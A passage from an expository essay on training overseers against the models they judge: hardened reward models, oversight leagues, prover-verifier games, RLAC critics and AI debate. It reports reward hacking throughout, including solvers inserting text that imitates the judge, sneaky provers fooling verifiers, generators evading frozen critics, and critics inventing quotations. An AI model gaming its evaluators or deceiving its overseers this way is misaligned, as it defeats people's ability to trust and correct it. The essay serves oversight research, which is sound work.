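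The concavity also holds over probabilities, whereas training changes network weights. In a footnote, Juneja and colleagues say that an equilibrium among policies may not correspond to any setting of the weights, and they don't claim that their training finds one.

APRM outperformed ReST-MCTS, a reward model trained on automatically labelled solutions, on average when each was used to choose among candidate steps written by four language models. The paper reports an average improvement of 3.4 percentage points over five mathematics benchmarks and 5.3 points on JEEBench, which differs from the training problems. Averaging the scores in its main table gives smaller gains, about 2.3 and 3.1 points. APRM never did better than ReST-MCTS on MATH500, the benchmark closest to the training data, so the improvement came from less familiar problems.

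They also used the hardened model as the reward for reinforcement learning, which tests its signal more directly. A 12-billion-parameter policy solved 86.8% of MATH500, compared with 83.0% when ReST-MCTS supplied the reward and 80.0% when the reward depended only on the final answer. On JEEBench the figures were 58.6%, 51.6% and 48.2% respectively. The hardened model evidently gave the policy a useful direction, but training used GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards and so could have hidden smaller gaps between them.

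Removing the optimistic steps lowered average accuracy on three benchmarks from 85.2% to 79.2%, and removing the bonus for randomness lowered it to 80.9%. These results fit the theory, but we can't tell from final accuracy whether the weaker runs cycled. Juneja and colleagues call for more work on the dynamics of large-scale training and on algorithms that make it more stable.

### Hidden and meaningful gradients in image classifiers

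Earlier work on image classifiers gives reasons both to distrust hardening and to expect a better gradient from it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference against altered images. Seven depended on making the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by adding random or non-differentiable processing, or a computation so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. One attack technique kept the defence in the forward pass and used a smooth approximation in the backward pass, much like a straight-through estimator. The defences had left the classifiers' errors in place and only made them harder to find by following the gradient.

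A reward model with hidden gradients would be a poor guide for an image generator trained through those gradients. It would also resist gradient-guided attacks without protecting a language model's training, because policy-gradient training needs only the reward model's scores and could still find the exploits. One warning sign is that attacks without gradients succeed more often than attacks with them. Tamber and colleagues found that hardening against gradient-guided swaps reduced those attacks' success rate to 68.3% but left plausible word swaps, which don't use the reward model's gradient, at 97.0%. Hidden gradients might explain this gap, but training against only one type of attack is at least as likely an explanation, because word swaps were already the stronger attack before hardening and gradients are an unreliable guide to replacing whole tokens.

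Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reported a more hopeful result in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The gradients of an ordinary classifier's loss with respect to the pixels looked like noise, but in classifiers trained on worst-case small alterations they followed edges and other features that people recognise. These robust classifiers were less accurate on unaltered images. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used a robust classifier's gradients to generate and repair images.

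For image reward models, this predicts a pathwise gradient that changes recognisable features instead of adding imperceptible patterns. For text, it predicts that differences in score would follow differences in quality more closely, possibly with some loss of ordinary accuracy. The reinforcement learning results from APRM and the slight losses of accuracy in REFORM are compatible with the prediction for text. However, the image classifiers learned to withstand small changes to every pixel, while a language model can exploit a reward model with a completely different answer.

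### Measuring the spread of rewards

Final policies can't show whether hardening makes rewards flatter, and none of the four hardening studies compares reward variance before and after hardening in its main results. Such a comparison would need some care because exploits also add to the variance. Suppose a policy gives mediocre and good answers 49.5% of the time each and an exploit 1% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 10 respectively. The variance is 1.14. If hardening lowers the exploit's score to 0 and changes nothing else, the variance falls to 0.25, even though the gap between the mediocre and good answers is still 1.

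Developers could separate the two effects by sampling several answers to each prompt from one fixed policy and comparing the raw scores from both versions of the reward model. If the variance fell only when they included known exploits, that would be the intended result of hardening. If it also fell among the other answers, the policy would have less to learn from, unless developers rescaled the rewards and the smaller gaps still exceeded the reward model's errors.

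## Must an overseer trained against its subject fail in the same ways?

When a learned evaluator misjudges a picture or a short story, people can usually check the work themselves. They can't reliably check the work of some AI systems, so some oversight researchers have proposed training an automated overseer against the system it judges. Because this arrangement resembles a GAN, the overseer might have the same problem as a discriminator, which gives the generator misleading feedback when it is weak and no useful gradient when it is nearly perfect.

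### The argument from the overseer's lead

In an oversight league, a 2022 scheme, an agent and an evaluator train against each other. The agent looks for outputs that the evaluator overrates, and the evaluator learns to reject them. Both also train against older versions of their opponent, a form of replay. Developers harden the evaluator further, for example against the inputs it rates most highly, to keep it slightly ahead of the agent.

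The case for leagues assumes that an agent with even a minor lead could exploit the evaluator and make its advantage permanent. It also assumes that the agent can learn only while the evaluator's lead stays within a fairly small interval. The evidence offered for this interval is that GANs work even though their two networks are never perfectly matched. Supporters conclude that the agent and the evaluator can improve in step, but a pessimist could use the same assumptions to argue the opposite:

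1. A safe overseer must stay ahead of the system it judges.
2. An evaluator that is far ahead gives no usable training signal.
3. Therefore, a safe overseer can't teach.

The conclusion also requires that the lead an overseer needs for safety be large enough to destroy the training signal. If an overseer needed a lead of 5 on some scale and the signal lasted up to a lead of 20, developers could have both safety and a usable signal. GAN experiments help estimate only the second number.

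Supervised learning also casts doubt on the small interval. Correct labels are about as far ahead of an untrained network as an evaluator can be, yet the network learns from them. However, a label gives the right answer, while many evaluators return only a score, so what form the evaluator's feedback takes may matter more than how far ahead it is.

### What does it mean to be ahead?

In the case for leagues, an evaluator is ahead if the agent can't game it, whereas a GAN's discriminator is ahead if it can tell generated outputs from real ones. These are different abilities. A discriminator that recognises every current output may still be easy to fool with new ones, and a reward model that is hard to game may give a wide range of scores to the policy's ordinary answers. The flat signal from a perfect discriminator is therefore weak evidence that an overseer would also give a flat signal if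 it were hard to game, which is what safety requires.

An overseer that is generally more capable than the agent may still know less about a particular output. Suppose an agent has to draw an original picture but copies an existing one with small changes. The agent needs to have seen only that picture, but the overseer may have to compare the result with every picture it could have been copied from. Seeing which images the agent used could therefore help the overseer catch the copy as much as greater ability would.

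### Strict and graded judgements

Whether a strong evaluator gives a signal depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a good answer has to pass ten checks, and the current policy passes each independently with probability ½. A strong overseer can see the results of all ten checks, and a weak one can see only three. The policy samples 16 answers per prompt.

| Overseer | Judgement | Average result | Groups of 16 with different rewards |
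|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | accepts only if all ten checks pass | 0.1% accepted | 2% |
| Weak | accepts if its three checks pass | 12.5% accepted | 88% |
| Strong | counts the checks passed | score of 5 | almost 100% |

If the overseers can only accept or reject, the policy learns more from the weak one, as the pessimist expects, but it learns to pass only three of the ten checks. If the strong overseer instead reports how many checks an answer passed, it gives a useful signal about all ten. It could also compare two answers and pick the one that passed more checks, which would give a clear winner 82% of the time.

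Scoring an answer by how many checks it passes is also risky, because it may pass nine and fail the only one that matters. Developers have to choose between requiring an answer to pass every check, which gives a model early in training almost no signal, and giving partial credit, which may reward useless answers.

### Changing the reference instead of the evaluator

A discriminator can saturate because the generator can't do something that every reference example does. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, a page on Arbital, a website that hosted early writing on AI alignment, gives the example of an imitator that can't solve Sudoku puzzles, which the people in the example always solve. A distinguisher that checks the solutions can therefore recognise the imitator every time. The page lists this as an advantage because it reveals that the imitation has failed. But if every attempt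 gets the same verdict, the imitator can't learn from the verdicts.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed making the human examples easier to imitate. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, an evaluator tries to tell a person's work from an AI system's. The AI system tries to pass as the person, and the person tries to pass as the AI system while still completing the task. For example, if a robot's block tower always falls when the robot stacks as fast as a person, the person can slow down to a speed the robot can match.

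In GAN terms, the person moves the data towards the generator's outputs until the two overlap, so developers don't have to weaken the discriminator. But the AI system can learn only behaviour that both it and the person can produce and that the evaluator can't tell apart. If the person can only walk and the AI system can only crawl, they have no way of moving in common. Christiano also accepted, based on early GANs, that the evaluator and the learner need to be roughly matched. Arbital's *Reward engineering* suggests using the adversarial framework to combine the benefits of imitation and of rewarding actions that a person approves of. These proposals included no experiments to show whether a person could find suitable demonstrations for a difficult task.

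Many tasks don't require a reference. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, even one no person would write. For such tasks, the evaluator's standard can come from outside the contest between the two models.

### A critic that has to prove its claims

The evaluator in an oversight league has only one outside standard, a fixed set of examples that people approve of. It also learns from a growing set of bad examples that the agent produces. One objection is that many evaluators would fit all of these examples, and nothing in the contest favours the one that people want. The agent might therefore become very good at something that is just easy to measure. GANs offer some support for both sides, since their outputs still contain artefacts but come close to data that nobody can define.

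*RLAC* (2025) trains a generator against a critic and uses an external validator to score them. The critic is a language model that reads an output and identifies one likely flaw, such as a false date in a biography or an input that breaks a program. The validator checks only that claim. If the flaw is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed, so the critic gains nothing by inventing flaws. Each model then trains on pairs of its own outputs, one a success and the other a failure.

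In the main test, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote eight-sentence biographies. FactScore is the share of a text's claims that are correct according to Wikipedia.

| Training | FactScore | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.653 | – |
| Existing reward model | 0.723 | – |
| Check every claim | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 0.889 | 76,800 |

FactScore was also the validator during training, so any mistakes it makes could have inflated the last two results. This doesn't explain RLAC's small lead over checking every claim, since both methods used the same validator. For programming, RLAC averaged 56.6 across several benchmarks, compared with 55.9 for a method that ran every available test. RLAC used about 192,000 test runs instead of 7.86 million.

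Training was slightly unstable at first. The FactScore dropped from 0.653 to 0.641 while the critic was still learning to find obvious mistakes, and then rose. Freezing the critic caused a more lasting problem. In a test with a smaller model, the generator quickly learned to evade the frozen critic, and soon about 81% of the facts the critic flagged as wrong were correct, compared with about 60% by the sixteenth round for a critic that kept training. The frozen critic led to a slightly higher FactScore, 0.825 against 0.817, but only because the generator wrote fewer facts, both right and wrong.

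When random labels replaced the validator's results, the FactScore ended at 0.607, below the smaller model's starting score of 0.619. Training the models against each other evidently did not help without accurate information from outside.

An outside standard doesn't prevent saturation, however. Before training, the larger model's biographies contained about 34 facts, of which 65% were correct. If the errors were independent, fewer than one biography in two million would have none. A perfect critic would find a real flaw in nearly every biography, so the generator would almost always earn 0 and there would be almost no successful outputs to form pairs. A critic that picked facts at random would give a graded score, because each biography's average reward would equal its share of correct facts. So RLAC's training depends on the critic being imperfect, at least early on. The method that checked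 every claim caught every error its validator could detect, but it still taught the generator well because it added up the results.

### Provers and verifiers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the known answers to school mathematics problems as their outside standard. They trained a small verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. They also trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. Its reward favoured correct solutions that the verifier scored highly in the helpful role, and incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly in the sneaky role. In each round, they retrained the verifier from its original state on a mixture of solutions from all the earlier rounds, which again works like replay.

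Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. People given 45 seconds to check each solution also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work.

| Verifier's compute, relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | unstable training, weak provers, solutions hard to check |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | verifiers became more robust over the rounds |
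| equal | verifier did not become more robust; strong prover, solutions hard to check |

This looks like a small range in which the verifier's lead is useful. The prover trained with the largest verifier performed well, so it must have received a usable gradient, and the failure at the upper end was not caused by a vanishing signal. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although they can't rule out badly chosen settings. In a version without roles, where the prover only maximised the verifier's score, larger verifiers raised the prover's peak accuracy. The useful verifiers had much less compute than their provers, so their advantage must have come from the answer labels and the fact that checking can be easier than solving.

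The game's outcome depended on how the provers were rewarded. The successful version gave a reward of −1 to every solution that was less convincing than average, even if its answer was right for the prover's role. Another version gave a fixed penalty whenever the answer was wrong for the role, and otherwise used the verifier's score. In that version, the sneaky prover became faster at finding exploits between the first round and the third, when it should have become slower. Kirchner and colleagues think that the two roles developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without judging correctness. Fanconi and colleagues' discriminator had the same fault when it learned to distinguish expert reasoning from the policy's.

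The sneaky solutions also show the risk of graded scores. According to GPT-4's ratings of short passages, the average passage became sounder over the rounds, but the worst remained very poor. An overseer that averaged passage quality would have given higher and higher scores to solutions with a wrong answer.

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a gap known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates correctness from legibility by keeping the solver fixed and training another model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. It reports stable training and no loss of accuracy, but it judges the gain in legibility only qualitatively and proposes studies with human readers as future work.

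### Debate before a weaker judge

Labels like these are often unavailable during training, so the overseer may have to rely on arguments. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue against each other in short statements. A person then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. By analogy with complexity theory, they argued that perfect play could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

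Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a version of this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), with a language model as the judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) A solver answers a competition mathematics problem, a critic attacks the solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learns to be both solver and critic, while the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays frozen. The judge votes eight times on each solution. The solver's reward r is the share of votes that call the answer correct, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. Averaging the votes gives a graded reward, so two solutions can earn 0.25 and 0.75 where a single vote might have rejected both.

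| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads the critic's attack | 74.7% |
| Program compares the answer with the correct one | 77.3% |

The difference after the peak mattered more than these two points. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the truth. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained passages written to look as if they came from the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. This would be a practical advantage, because in real use developers have no answer labels for deciding when to stop training.

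For most of training, the overseer in this experiment was weaker than the system it judged. This counts against the premise that an overseer must always be ahead, if "ahead" means more capable at the task. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge further by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The solver exploited this judge sooner, as the premise predicts. But letting the solver respond to the critic before the verdict raised accuracy nearly to the level reached with the standard judge without that step. An overseer can apparently make up for some lack of ability with help from the models it oversees.

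The debate was hard to balance. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability and limited the critic's visible text to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every prompt. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in these runs. They think the critic has a natural advantage because it can adapt its attack to the solution, whereas the solver has to prepare for any attack.

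A critic that always wins resembles a perfect discriminator, since every solution earns a reward of 0. But this critic won by exploiting the judge's bias toward long texts, not by being right. A flat reward alone would have left accuracy roughly unchanged. The collapse in accuracy suggests that the remaining differences in reward made the solver worse, or that training the critic damaged the solver's skills, which depend on the same parameters.

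Even with the word limit, the critic didn't become honest. Some prompts included instructions to confirm correct solutions, but its reward favoured attacking them, and late in training it rarely admitted that a solution was correct. Against the weakened judge, it often made up quotations. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a determined lawyer. Its dishonesty worries them less than one might expect, because developers discard the critic after training and keep only the solver. They still worry that the word limit may prevent the critic from explaining subtle errors.

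Kenton and colleagues tried other changes to avoid these problems. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions guarantees a difference in reward, but the solver exploited this judge faster than one that read a single solution. Allowing draws or using frozen critics did no better than having no critic. They also discuss a similar study by Wells and colleagues from the same year, in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic increasingly misled the judge. They suspect that study's tasks were too easy for the models, which left little room to learn honest criticism.

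### Can an outside standard stop the cycling?

A debate can cycle even with a frozen judge, because the solver and the critic still change in response to each other. Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by having each player face versions of the other from slightly earlier and later in training. In a steady cycle like the Dirac-GAN's, newer versions would keep doing better than older ones against the same opponent. The critic stopped showing this improvement after about 25% of training and the solver after about 40%, and the researchers saw no clear cycling. Comparing versions from far apart in training would be a better test, since old strategies should start to work again if the players are cycling.

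Nor does reliable information from outside remove the rotation, since the Dirac-GAN circles even though its discriminator always has correct labels. An outside grader can stop this if it scores the generator's output directly. Suppose the grader adds −(κ/2)(θ − b)² to what the generator maximises, where b is the output it likes best and κ is the weight of its score. Near the solution, the parameters then change at the rates

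θ′ = ψ/2 − κ(θ − b), ψ′ = −θ/2

If b is 0, the eigenvalues are the same as with an R1 penalty of weight κ, so the orbit shrinks. If b is nonzero, the grader is biased, but the generator can still settle at θ = 0 because the discriminator's slope settles at ψ = −2κb, which cancels the bias. In the full equations, this point is stable for small steps if κb² is below 1.

A rough outside score could therefore stabilize training without determining its final result, if the discriminator has good data to correct the score's bias. RLAC's validator doesn't obviously have this effect, because it checks only the flaw the critic has chosen. A debate judge reads the solution itself, but no second evaluator with reliable data corrects the judge's bias.

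### Tasks with no answer to check

The best results in these games come from tasks where someone can establish the truth. RLAC needs a reliable validator, and Kirchner and colleagues needed correct answers to train both players. Kenton and colleagues used correct answers only for measurement in their main experiments, but false arguments are still comparatively easy to expose in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound from persuasive reasoning when a question has no objective answer. Developers need oversight most for tasks such as open-ended research, where an outside check may be unavailable or take years.

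Reliable labels for the critic may not be enough either. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on fixed solutions, with a reward based on the correct answers. When they rewarded the critic's own verdict, it learned to classify the solutions reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing a frozen judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too noisy to give a clear signal, or its verdicts may have changed too little in response to the critic's arguments. In either case, the critic could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but the judge did not turn its arguments into a useful reward.

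For tasks without clear answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring progress with a more powerful language model that takes no part in training. This would reveal exploits that fool only the weaker judge used in training, but it would miss errors that both judges make. Models with similar training may share many such errors.
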